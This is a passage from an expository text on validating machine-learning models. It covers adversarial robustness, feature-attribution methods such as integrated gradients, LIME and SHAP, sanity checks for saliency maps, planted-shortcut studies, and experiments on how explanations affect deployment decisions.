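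It also doesn't show that the patterns are appropriate. The test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs, so a pattern could result from how somebody gathered or processed the images, like the lettering on the COVID-19 X-rays. It could also be a fur texture too fine for people to notice, which would be causally relevant and would probably hold in other collections. A defender of the argument could keep the premise by counting only features that people can notice as appropriate, but would then have to reject the retinal network for using differences that eye doctors had not learned to see.

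Truera lists the paper by Ilyas and colleagues as further reading for the demonstration where Datta and colleagues presented their claim, but the paper gives the best reason to doubt that claim.

### Where a small change should alter the answer

Some inputs lie close to a real boundary between answers. Leino and colleagues point out that no model can be locally robust at every input unless it gives the same answer everywhere, because some inputs will always lie arbitrarily close to where its answer changes.

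Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves a version of this for realistic inputs. Suppose a series of realistic images leads from a picture of a 2 to a picture of a 3, with each image within ε of the one before. If the model answers "2" at the start and is robust at every step, its answer cannot change, so it calls the final 3 a "2". If all realistic images are connected in this way, a behaviour can be robust throughout only if the model shows it on every input or on none.

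Leino and colleagues let the model abstain in a margin between classes, so two inputs within ε of each other never receive different labels. Abstaining makes sense for a blurred digit that a person could check, but less so for a photograph of a dog beside a cat, where either label would be acceptable. Leino and Fredrikson (2021) argue in *Relaxing Local Robustness* that a model does not need to strictly separate the two labels in such cases.

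A changed prediction is a mistake only if the right answer has stayed the same. For linear models, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that adversarial examples exist when an input lies closer to the model's decision boundary than to the true one.

In tables of data, such as loan applications, human perception does not define a "small" change. Suppose a bank rescales incomes of $0–$200,000 and counts of 0–10 missed payments to run from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.05, a robust model's decision must stay the same when income changes by $10,000, but it may change with one missed payment, which counts as 0.1. If the bank had set the top of the income scale at $1 million, the same ε would cover $50,000, and perception gives no reason to prefer either scale. One missed payment is also the smallest possible change to that entry, and it might properly change the decision.

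Measurement error is a better guide than perception to which changes count as small. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that, when classes are well separated, a classifier has no good reason to respond to differences too small for the sensor to record. A pneumonia model, for example, should not reverse its advice because of a difference within the thermometer's margin of error, unless the patient was already a borderline case. For automated decisions, Hornischer suggests a different standard, which counts two applicants as similar if they differ only in protected attributes such as gender or disability. Robustness then becomes a ban on discrimination, which is closer to the permission reading of "appropriate" than to a requirement about numerically small changes.

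Datta and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong, but a weaker one is reasonable. If an input is far from any true boundary and a change too small to matter alters the prediction, that is evidence of a fault, and the validator should test whether the model's accuracy holds in new settings. Fragility matters more when people have a reason to cheat, because a fraudster can exploit even a pattern that is real in honest transactions.

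### Robust models that are unsound

Robustness is also not sufficient for soundness. A model that answers "low risk" for every patient, or one that always abstains, is locally robust at every input for any ε, but it is useless. Leino and colleagues therefore report the share of test inputs on which a model is both correct and provably robust. Their best handwritten-digit model achieved 63% for changes of up to 1.58 in straight-line distance.

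That measure would expose the constant model but might miss a robust shortcut. Suppose all the horse photographs in a collection carry a large dark watermark, and a network answers "horse" whenever the average darkness of that area exceeds 0.5. With the watermark, the average is 0.8. Changing every pixel by 0.01 moves the average by at most 0.01, so an attacker would have to change each pixel by 0.3 to alter the answer. The network is very robust and would score well on test photographs from the same collection, but it would also label a car with the watermark "horse".

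A robustness guarantee also covers only the kind of change it is defined for. Hornischer mentions stickers that make models read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A sticker changes a few pixels by a lot, so a guarantee about small changes to every pixel does not rule out this error.

### Training for robustness and what it costs

The usual way to make a network robust is *adversarial training*. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes it as a minimisation over a worst case:

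minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is a training input, y is its correct answer, and δ is a permitted change, such as one of at most 0.01 per pixel. L is the loss, a number that increases as the model's answer gets worse. For each training image, the training program searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered image, and repeats both steps many times.

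In an early version of adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced a network's error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead left it between 86% and 91%. But they tested the network with the same attack they had used in training, and a stronger attack might have caused more errors. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, note that researchers had broken many proposed defences with stronger attacks.

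A proof avoids that weakness. Leino and colleagues calculate a limit on how fast each class's score can change as the input changes. Suppose "dog" leads "cat" by 0.5 and neither score can change by more than 2 per unit of distance the input moves. If an attack moves the input by at most 0.1, the lead can shrink by at most (2 + 2) × 0.1 = 0.4, so "cat" cannot overtake "dog".

Robust networks have often been less accurate on ordinary inputs. Tsipras and colleagues use an artificial task to show how this can happen. One feature gives the right answer 95% of the time, and many others are each barely informative but together give it more than 99% of the time. An attacker can reverse the combined answer of the weak features by shifting each one slightly. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any model with 99% ordinary accuracy on this task has at most 19% accuracy under attack. A model that uses only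 the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. On real images, they found that adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy when training data were scarce but lowered it when they used the whole dataset.

The proof may not apply to real tasks. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attacker in the artificial task does not produce proper adversarial examples. The reversed weak features are good evidence for the other answer, so the altered input may no longer have the same right answer. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off in image classification comes from the training methods and is not intrinsic, because images of different classes in the standard test sets are far enough apart for a model to be both accurate and robust.

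These findings suggest that the loss of accuracy is avoidable in principle for many image tasks, but they are too old to show how large it is for current models. Hornischer still calls the lack of robustness a major issue for modern AI. An organisation choosing between an ordinary and a robust network should measure the accuracy of both on its own cases.

### Clearer attributions

Datta and colleagues supported their claim by comparing explanations of models trained with and without a robust objective. Robust networks tend to have clearer feature attributions. Tsipras and colleagues plotted how strongly each pixel affected the loss. The plots looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for robust ones they followed edges and other visible parts of the object. The researchers call these experiments exploratory and propose that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes that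 people also ignore.

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) give a geometrical explanation in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*. In a linear model, the most direct path to the boundary between two answers has the same direction everywhere, and they regard that direction as the only faithful explanation of the classification. A deep network's boundary has many segments, and an attribution may point towards one that is not nearby. Robust networks have smoother boundaries, so their attributions should point more accurately towards the nearest segment. On ImageNet, the average distance between a simple attribution and one calculated at the nearest boundary they could find was 8.48 for an ordinary network and 0.41 for a robust one. Part of this difference may reflect smaller attribution values in the robust network.

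They also measured how much of the attribution fell inside a box drawn around the object in each of 1,500 photographs. For one common method, the share was 0.50 in the ordinary network and 0.65 in the robust one. A related measure, based on the overlap between the box and the highlighted pixels, hardly differed (0.34 and 0.33).

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, studied *1-Lipschitz* networks, whose output cannot change by more than the input does. They trained five networks on different parts of CIFAR-10 and scored, from 0 to 1, whether attributions for the same photograph were similar when two networks were both right and different when only one was. For six of the seven attribution methods, 1-Lipschitz networks scored higher than ordinary ones, in one case 0.90 against 0.15. For the other method they scored lower, 0.24 against 0.49. Both kinds of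 network were about 78% accurate, but Ilyas and colleagues' ordinary network reached 95.3% on the same collection, so the result does not rule out that the constraint limits accuracy.

Clarity and consistency are different from faithfulness. Fel and colleagues found that damaging a network's weights, or training it on wrong labels, made its attributions less consistent but hardly affected the researchers' measure of faithfulness, so a faithful attribution can describe a bad model.

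Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on patterns people cannot see, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. The noisy picture from an ordinary network may therefore be accurate. Adversarial training can change a model so that a clear explanation of it is also accurate, but that explanation does not describe the ordinary network a hospital may already be using.

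Wang and colleagues' geometrical argument gives some reason to expect attributions to be more faithful in robust networks, at least about nearby boundaries, but their box test cannot confirm this. They chose boxes over measures of faithfulness because they wanted to know whether a network associates relevant features with the label. If the horse network relied on a watermark in the corner of the photograph, a faithful attribution would highlight the watermark and score low on the box test because it missed the horse.

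## Faithfulness: whether an explanation describes the model correctly

If a feature attribution highlights the watermark in a horse photograph, it exposes a serious fault only if the network relies on the watermark. If the network relies on the horse instead, the attribution may lead a validator to reject a good model. The opposite error is more dangerous, because an attribution that wrongly highlights the horse makes a network that relies on the watermark look sound. Validators therefore need to know what an attribution method calculates and how to check it.

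### How the main methods work

The simplest attribution is the *gradient*. For a model f and a feature xᵢ, the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, it is the feature's weight.

Gradients can miss a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output would be 0 instead of 1 if x were 0. Their alternative, *integrated gradients*, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that represents the absence of any information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradients on the way:

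IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice a program approximates the integral from the gradient at 20 to 300 points. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. This property is called *completeness*. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, integrated gradients give x an attribution of 1.

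Sundararajan and colleagues derived integrated gradients from a list of properties that any attribution should have, because they could not find an experiment that distinguished a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. They also argued that it is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable features equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives new sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies.

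*LIME*, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, needs only black-box access. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the results. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, used a version with 100 copies that can be written as:

minimise over w and b the average of (f(z) − b − w·z)² + λ‖w‖²

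The altered copies are z, the weights w are the attributions, b is a constant, and λ sets a penalty that discourages large weights.

*Shapley values* come from economics, where they divide the cost of a project among its participants. The calculation starts from the baseline and switches the features to their actual values one at a time, recording how much each switch changes the output. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order of switching:

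φᵢ = average over all orders of [ f(after switching i) − f(just before switching i) ]

Ten features can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so programs usually estimate the average from a sample. SHAP, the best-known version, also averages over many baselines taken from the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that mixing the input with a baseline could distort the results, because some mixtures are unlike anything in the training data. For example, a mixture of two hospital records might describe a pregnant man.

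### One prediction, two pairs of numbers

Take the function f = x₁ × x₂ at the point (1, 2), with the baseline (0, 0). The output is 2.

The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which is 2, and the gradient for x₂ is x₁, which is 1. For integrated gradients, the points on the line from the baseline are (α, 2α). The attribution to x₁ is 1 × ∫₀¹ 2α dα = 1, and the attribution to x₂ is 2 × ∫₀¹ α dα = 1. For Shapley values, switching x₁ first leaves the output at 0, and switching x₂ then raises it to 2, so x₂ is credited with the full 2. In the other order, x₁ is credited with the full 2, so each feature's average credit is 1.

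| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 2 | 1 | How fast does the output change if this feature changes slightly? |
| LIME, without the penalty | about 2 | about 1 | Which linear formula best matches the model near this input? |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 | How much of the difference from the baseline belongs to each feature, if all of them move together? |
| Shapley values | 1 | 1 | How much belongs to each feature, if they switch one at a time in an average order? |

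All of these numbers are correct. Someone who wants to raise the output with a small change needs the gradients, because adding 0.1 to x₁ raises it to 2.2 while adding 0.1 to x₂ raises it only to 2.1. Someone who wants to divide the output of 2 between the features needs integrated gradients or Shapley values. Multiplying each gradient by its feature's value would give 2 and 2, which add up to twice the output.

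Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), again with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients give x₁ the whole output of 1, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line from the baseline to (1, 3). Shapley values give each feature ½, because the output rises only when both features have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective.

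Attributions also depend on the baseline, even when the model and the input stay the same. If the baseline in the multiplication example is (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), x₁ has the same value in the input and the baseline, so its attribution falls from 1 to 0.

TruLens, the software that Datta and colleagues presented, leaves several of these choices to the user. The user chooses which output to explain. If grass raises a network's "dog" and "cat" scores equally, an explanation of the "dog" score will highlight grass, but an explanation of the difference between the scores will not. The user also chooses which inputs to average the gradients over. A single photograph gives the ordinary gradient, while points on the line from a baseline to the photograph give the average that integrated gradients use. The user can choose the layer too, because TruEra designed the library to explain a network's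 internal values as well as its inputs. An explanation at an internal layer might show that a "dog" answer depended on a unit that responds to ears, which the user could only guess from a map of pixels.

### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation is *plausible* if it looks right to the person reading it, whether or not it is faithful. For the network that relies on a watermark, an explanation that highlights the horse is plausible but false, and the faithful explanation, which highlights the watermark, may look like a mistake. According to TruEra, a good explanation captures what the model does without reinforcing preconceptions about what it ought to do.

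An explanation, like a model, needs a contract, which should specify the question its method answers. The attribution of 1 to x₁ correctly describes the difference from the baseline, but a reader who takes it as the effect of a small change will draw a false conclusion from a correct calculation.

There is usually no correct attribution to compare an explanation with, so it is tempting to judge it by its plausibility. A common alternative is to delete the pixels with the highest attributions and measure how far the model's score drops. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the score may drop only because a photograph with holes in it is unlike anything the network was trained on. Fel and colleagues add that these tests have to replace the deleted pixels with something, and that the choice of replacement may favour attribution methods that use the same one as their baseline.

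### Randomisation checks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed that if an explanation method describes what a network has learned, its output should change when that learning is destroyed. A *saliency map* is a feature attribution drawn as an image.

In their first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. In their second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, so that it had to memorise the training images and did no better than chance on new ones. They compared explanations of this network with explanations of one trained on the true labels.

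Ordinary gradients changed substantially in both tests, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network to produce a coarse map. *Guided backpropagation*, which discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, produced almost the same picture however many layers the researchers randomised. It still highlighted most of a handwritten 0 when the network had learned from shuffled labels.

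For integrated gradients, the correlation between the signed attributions and the originals fell to zero almost as soon as the researchers randomised the network's top layers. However, the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks. Integrated gradients multiply the gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline, so with a black baseline the shapes in the photograph remain visible even when the gradients are noise. Someone judging by eye could easily have mistaken the picture for an explanation of a working network.

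Adebayo and colleagues made the same point with an edge detector, a standard tool that finds sharp changes of brightness in an image. It uses no model, yet its pictures closely resembled some of the saliency maps. An edge detector will outline a bird whether a network recognises birds or branches or has learned nothing, and readers find the outline plausible because they expect the bird to matter.

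Failing a randomisation check is good evidence against a method for the network and images tested, but perhaps not for others. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the data. It tested images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object for trained networks and passed the modified check. When a photograph contains a single prominent object, the saliency maps for trained and random networks may both show that object, which makes the check harder to interpret.

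Passing is weaker evidence. It shows that an explanation depends on the model, but a wrong explanation can depend on the model too.

### Planted shortcuts

A stricter test needs a model whose use of a feature is already known. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) created such models by planting shortcut features in the training images. They used dog photographs, knee X-rays, and hand X-rays from which a network estimates bone age. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class in each collection.

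To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the shortcut to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called a network faulty if this moved more than 85% of the images into the shortcut's class, and normal if it moved fewer than 10% for every shortcut and class.

They then tested four attribution methods: gradients, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image. They compared each attribution with a picture that highlighted only the shortcut, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. They treated scores of 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for images containing the hospital tag.

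| Images and network | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, faulty network | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, normal network | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, faulty network | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, normal network | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The methods highlighted the tag whether or not the network used it. For dogs, the gradients of the normal network matched the tag slightly better than those of the faulty one. A validator who saw the tag highlighted in a dog photograph would have learned almost nothing about whether the network relied on it. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the 2018 randomisation checks, scored highest at finding a known tag. It also scored highest at highlighting a tag the network did not use, as one would expect if it mostly traces prominent shapes. None of the methods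 reliably revealed the blurred background.

The researchers also tested the case where nobody suspects the shortcut and the validator sees only images without it. They compared the attributions of faulty and normal networks on these images, reasoning that if the attributions were very similar, the validator would have no warning. They conclude that the methods give no warning, but their results support this poorly. The similarity was only 0.32–0.42 for every method except guided backpropagation, so the explanations did differ. The conclusion may still be right, because a validator usually has one network and no normal version to compare it with, and an unusual-looking map does not show what is wrong.

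Their test of TCAV provides better support. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept chosen by the user. For hands, the concepts included regions that radiologists examine, such as the wrist. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them explicitly. When they tested only the medical concepts, the results for faulty and normal networks did not differ significantly. A third type of explanation, which lists the training images that most influenced a prediction, likewise required the user to know which image to ask about.

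The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use. When people weren't warned that the network might rely on shortcuts, those who saw explanations gave the faulty network a median rating of 3, and those who saw none gave it a 4. When people were warned, only those using TCAV clearly rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

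These results suggest that attributions are more useful for following up a suspicion than for discovering an unknown fault. Adebayo and colleagues advise validators to use images that contain the suspected shortcut and to explain the class it is linked to. Because of the false alarms, a validator should then change the feature and see whether the prediction changes. The researchers used this same check to establish which networks were faulty, and it needs only black-box access.

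### Why some attributions cannot answer the question

The planted-shortcut study left open whether better attribution methods would solve the problem. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a limit that applies to integrated gradients, SHAP and every other method that is complete and *linear*. A method is linear in their sense if, whenever a model is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own term alone.

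An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Three models estimate the chance that a bank will approve a loan from the applicant's income alone. The applicant earns $50,000, the baseline income is $20,000, and each model's estimate changes linearly between the incomes in the table.

| Model | $20,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 | Attribution to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
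| B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

When a model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's attribution to equal the output at $50,000 minus the output at $20,000. Models A and B therefore get the same attribution, although earning more would help the applicant under A and hurt her under B. Models A and C behave identically between $40,000 and $60,000 but get different attributions. The applicant therefore can't tell from an attribution of 0.3 whether earning more would help her, or conclude from an attribution of 0 that her income makes no difference.

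The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose someone wants to tell apart two kinds of behaviour near an input, such as rising and falling with income, using only the attribution. The guaranteed rates at which any rule recognises rising models and falling models add up to at most 1. A coin toss achieves this, with 0.5 for each. The proof, like the table, relies on the fact that changing what a model does far from the input can give it any attribution without changing its behaviour near the input.

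The theorem applies only if the set of possible models is rich enough to contain these constructions, as it is for moderately large neural networks but not for linear models. The baseline must also include values outside the range that the person is asking about. The theorem doesn't apply to gradients, because they don't depend on a baseline. In the table, gradients would correctly show approval rising with income under A and C and falling under B. But they are reliable only for small enough changes, so they would not show that B's approval rate changes direction at $40,000.

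The theorem concerns the worst case, and training may rarely produce a model like B, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran tests on eight standard datasets, training ten networks on each. They checked whether attributions showed which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The image test was severe because it assessed individual pixels, while people usually look at whole regions of a saliency map. The tabular results are therefore more relevant to a bank or hospital that uses records.

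Bilodeau and colleagues also criticise a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the overall survival result. This inference is unsafe, although the theorem does not strictly cover rules that are either on or off. If a rule improves the result when a second rule is absent and worsens it by the same amount when the second rule is present, its Shapley value is zero.

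Their remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model repeatedly to find out. To detect whether changing a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, one can try n random changes. If the output can change by at most L per unit of change in the feature, they show that the chance of detecting an effect is:

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a chance of about 92%. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together, reaching an estimated 20,000 for ten features. The method is practical for testing a suspected watermark that covers a few pixels, but it would not find a shortcut that could be anywhere in a photograph.

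### Agreement between explanations

People can also manipulate explanations to misrepresent a model. For this reason, and because the correct explanation is usually unknown, some researchers look for agreement between explanations instead. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) proposes two criteria.

*Explanation method robustness* applies to one method at a time. The method should give similar explanations for similar models, or for similar pairs of input and output, and different explanations for different ones. *Explanatory robustness* compares methods that share the same goal. If E₁(z) and E₂(z) are two methods' explanations of the same prediction z, converted to a common form, the distance between them should be small:

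d(E₁(z), E₂(z)) < ε

Different methods' explanations should usually be further apart for different predictions than for the same prediction, since methods that agree about everything may be agreeing for the wrong reason. Schuster and Boge would check that each method is robust before comparing it with others. Like witnesses with different motives, methods prone to different errors are unlikely to make the same mistake. Current methods often fail these criteria. Schuster and Boge cite studies in which SHAP and LIME rarely agreed, and they count the randomisation checks of 2018 as evidence that many saliency methods do not distinguish sufficiently between different models.

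Agreement between methods does not establish faithfulness, as Schuster and Boge acknowledge. For the loan models, integrated gradients and Shapley values with the same baseline must agree exactly, because completeness determines their values. Both methods give 0.3 for both A and B, without showing which way income affects the output. The requirement that different models get different explanations would expose the problem, but only to a validator who could compare both models.

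Disagreement between methods is also hard to interpret. In the multiplication example, gradients and integrated gradients disagree because they measure different things. Schuster and Boge try to exclude such comparisons by requiring that the methods share a goal, but that goal has to be more precise than "explain this prediction".

Fel and colleagues compare networks trained on different parts of the data because, they argue, removing a few photographs from training should not greatly change a trustworthy explanation. This comparison is a sensible test of whether a training procedure produces networks that rely on the same evidence, but a poor test of faithfulness, because networks with equal scores can rely on different features. If one network has learned faces and another has learned grass, faithful explanations of them should differ.

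Schuster and Boge say their proposal is purely conceptual and that nobody has yet measured how well meeting the criteria predicts a correct explanation. They suggest measuring this with models whose correct explanation is known. Models with planted shortcuts meet this requirement. Until someone does this, a validator can treat disagreement as a reason to investigate but should not treat agreement as proof that an explanation is correct.

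### A true description of the model is not a description of the world

Even a perfectly faithful explanation does not show whether the features a model uses are appropriate. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) examine scientists who train an accurate model, explain it, and conclude that the features it uses reveal how a disease or some other phenomenon works. They argue that this conclusion does not follow, no matter how reliable the model is or how faithful the explanation.

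A model is reliable if its outputs match what happens in the world, and an explanation is faithful if it describes the model correctly. Establishing both cannot show that the model works the way the phenomenon does, because neither involves examining how the phenomenon produces its outcomes. A more detailed explanation, even one that traces individual circuits inside the network, does not help because it adds detail only about the network.

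The X-ray networks that relied on lettering are the clearest example of Oh and Jin's argument. The attributions did not distinguish the lungs, which were relevant, from the letters, which were a shortcut. The researchers could tell them apart because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

In that case, testing in other hospitals exposed the fault. Oh and Jin then suppose that a patient's position on the X-ray matches the diagnosis in every hospital where anyone can test. A network that uses the position and a network that detects the disease would make identical predictions on all the available images, so further testing on such images could not distinguish them. An image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would, but by assumption none is available. Someone would have to edit an image or find a ward that X-rays everybody in the same position, and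 both require prior knowledge of the disease or the hospital.

A faithful explanation would help in this case by showing which network relies on position, but it would not show that position is the wrong thing to rely on.

Oh and Jin imagine two models that are right about every possible input. One works as the phenomenon does, and the other reaches the same outputs by different internal steps. Both can have perfectly faithful explanations. A scientist who infers how the phenomenon works from how her model works will be right only if she has the first model. Oh and Jin conclude that even then she would be right only by luck, because evidence she would have with either model cannot justify her belief.

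That principle is too strict as stated. A positive medical test can justify believing that a patient is ill even though some healthy people also test positive. Similarly, if accurate models usually worked the way their subjects do, a scientist would have some reason to think that hers did. But she would need separate evidence that they usually do, and Oh and Jin cite the philosopher Emily Sullivan's view that such models often work very differently from what they predict. Oh and Jin's main point therefore holds without the strict principle. They respond similarly to the suggestion that developers could build known causes into a model's design, arguing that the knowledge would then come from the developers and not from the explanation.

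The case of the two perfect models matters more to scientists than to hospitals, because a hospital could safely use either model to make predictions.

Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses, as long as people check those hypotheses against other knowledge or test them. The study of retinal photographs used explanations this way, and most of its hypotheses failed.

A validator who wants to know whether a feature is appropriate can also use an explanation as a list of candidates to check. If an explanation indicates that a pneumonia model relies on asthma, the validator can test this by changing the asthma entry and seeing whether the prediction changes. Whether the model should treat asthma as a sign of low risk depends on how hospitals care for asthmatics, which the validator has to learn from doctors.

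## How explanations affect people's decisions to deploy a model

When an explanation suggests that a model relies on the wrong feature, a validator must decide how much to count this against the model. The explanation helps only if it looks suspicious more often for faulty models than for sound ones and the validator responds to the difference. The validator can use probability theory to calculate how much such a warning should lower their confidence in the model. Researchers have studied how people respond by showing them explanations and recording their decisions.

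### What a warning is worth

Suppose that 20% of models like the one under review rely on a shortcut, and that an explanation tool flags 60% of those models and 30% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 rely on a shortcut, and the tool flags 120 of them. It also flags 240 of the 800 sound models. A flagged model therefore has a 33% chance of relying on a shortcut (120 of 360), compared with 12.5% for an unflagged model (80 of 640).

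Whether this changes the right decision depends on what mistakes cost. Let p be the chance that the model relies on a shortcut, A the cost of approving a model that does, and R the cost of rejecting a sound one. Rejection has the lower expected cost when:

p × A > (1 − p) × R, or equivalently A/R > (1 − p)/p

| Evidence | Chance of a shortcut | Reject if a wrong approval costs more than |
|---|---|---|
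| Tool not used | 20% | 4 times a wrong rejection |
| Flag | 33% | 2 times a wrong rejection |
| No flag | 12.5% | 7 times a wrong rejection |

If a wrong approval is three times as bad as a wrong rejection, the validator should approve the model by default but reject it after a flag. If it is five times as bad, the validator should reject the model by default but approve it when no flag appears. If it is less than twice or more than seven times as bad, the decision should be the same whether or not a flag appears.

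Suppose wrongly rejecting a model costs $100,000 and wrongly approving one costs $300,000. Of the 1,000 models, 200 rely on a shortcut, so approving them all would cost $60 million. Rejecting only the flagged models would cost $48 million, half from rejecting 240 sound models and half from approving 80 faulty ones. The tool is therefore worth up to $12,000 per model. But if a wrong approval costs $1 million, rejecting every model would cost $80 million, while approving the unflagged ones would cost $104 million. A hospital that used the tool to approve every unflagged model would then be worse off than if it had no tool and rejected them all.

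A tool that flagged 60% of both faulty and sound models would leave the chance that a flagged model is faulty at 20%. The attribution methods in the planted-shortcut study came close to this on dog photographs, where they highlighted the hospital tag whether or not the network used it.

A flag can still be useful if it leads to a better test. The validator might edit the suspected feature and see whether the prediction changes. Suppose this test catches 90% of shortcut models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, and its errors are independent of the tool's. For a model the tool has flagged, a positive result raises the chance of a shortcut from 33% to 90%, and a negative result lowers it to 5%.

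These calculations assume that the validator reads the tool's output correctly. In practice, the validator judges the model by looking at a coloured picture and may misread it. Experiments therefore need to include both faulty and sound models, and measure how often people with explanations reject each kind.

### Three different decisions

Ribeiro (2018), in *Model-Agnostic Explanations and Evaluation of Machine Learning*, distinguishes between trusting a model by acting on its predictions and trusting it by deploying it. Experiments on explanations also cover a third decision, which of two models to prefer. Researchers often cite results about one decision as evidence about the others, although people need different information for each.

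A developer choosing between two pneumonia models needs to know which is better, even if both are too dangerous to use. A validator deciding whether to approve a single model, as at a bank, has to compare it with a standard. A doctor who receives a single prediction needs to know whether that prediction is wrong, and finding a fault in the model may not be enough to tell. For example, a network that recognises horses by a watermark should be rejected, but it is still right about nearly every horse photograph that carries the watermark. An explanation that highlights the watermark would mislead a user who took it as a sign that the answer "horse" was wrong.

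### Choosing between models

In a thesis that includes an experiment on choosing between two classifiers, Ribeiro concludes that explanations help people evaluate models. A later experiment gives less reason to believe this. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) asked people with machine-learning experience to compare two networks meant to detect buses and trains. One had been trained on correctly labelled photographs, and the other on photographs in which cars, vans and trucks were labelled as buses and trains.

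Participants studied 32 example images with each network's prediction and confidence, then answered 12 questions about which network was more likely to be right about a given image and three about which they would deploy at a station. Some saw saliency maps only with the examples, while others also saw them with the questions. To estimate the most that a saliency map could help, the researchers also made an artificial "oracle" map whose highlighting followed simple rules and strongly indicated the right answer.

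| Saliency map | Correct answers, maps with examples only | Correct answers, maps with examples and questions |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| GradCAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

People who saw no maps got 67.8% right, and no group differed significantly from this figure after correction for multiple comparisons. This is weak evidence that the maps are useless, because the percentages are consistent with groups of only six or seven people. An improvement of 12 points, which a developer would value, could easily have gone undetected. The oracle result is more informative about the format, because participants interpreted the map in widely varying ways even when it nearly contained the answer.

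The maps affected what people understood. In the oracle groups, 42% of participants described the second network's tendency to respond to cars, compared with 17% of those without maps. But the oracle groups' choices did not improve significantly, perhaps because some participants did not see how much this tendency mattered.

### Approving or rejecting one model

The best-known experiment in favour of explanations concerns whether people approve a model. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

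Participants first saw ten predictions without explanations. The classifier mislabeled two animals, a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. More than a third of participants trusted it at this point, and slightly fewer than half mentioned that it might be using snow. After they saw the explanations, trust fell substantially.

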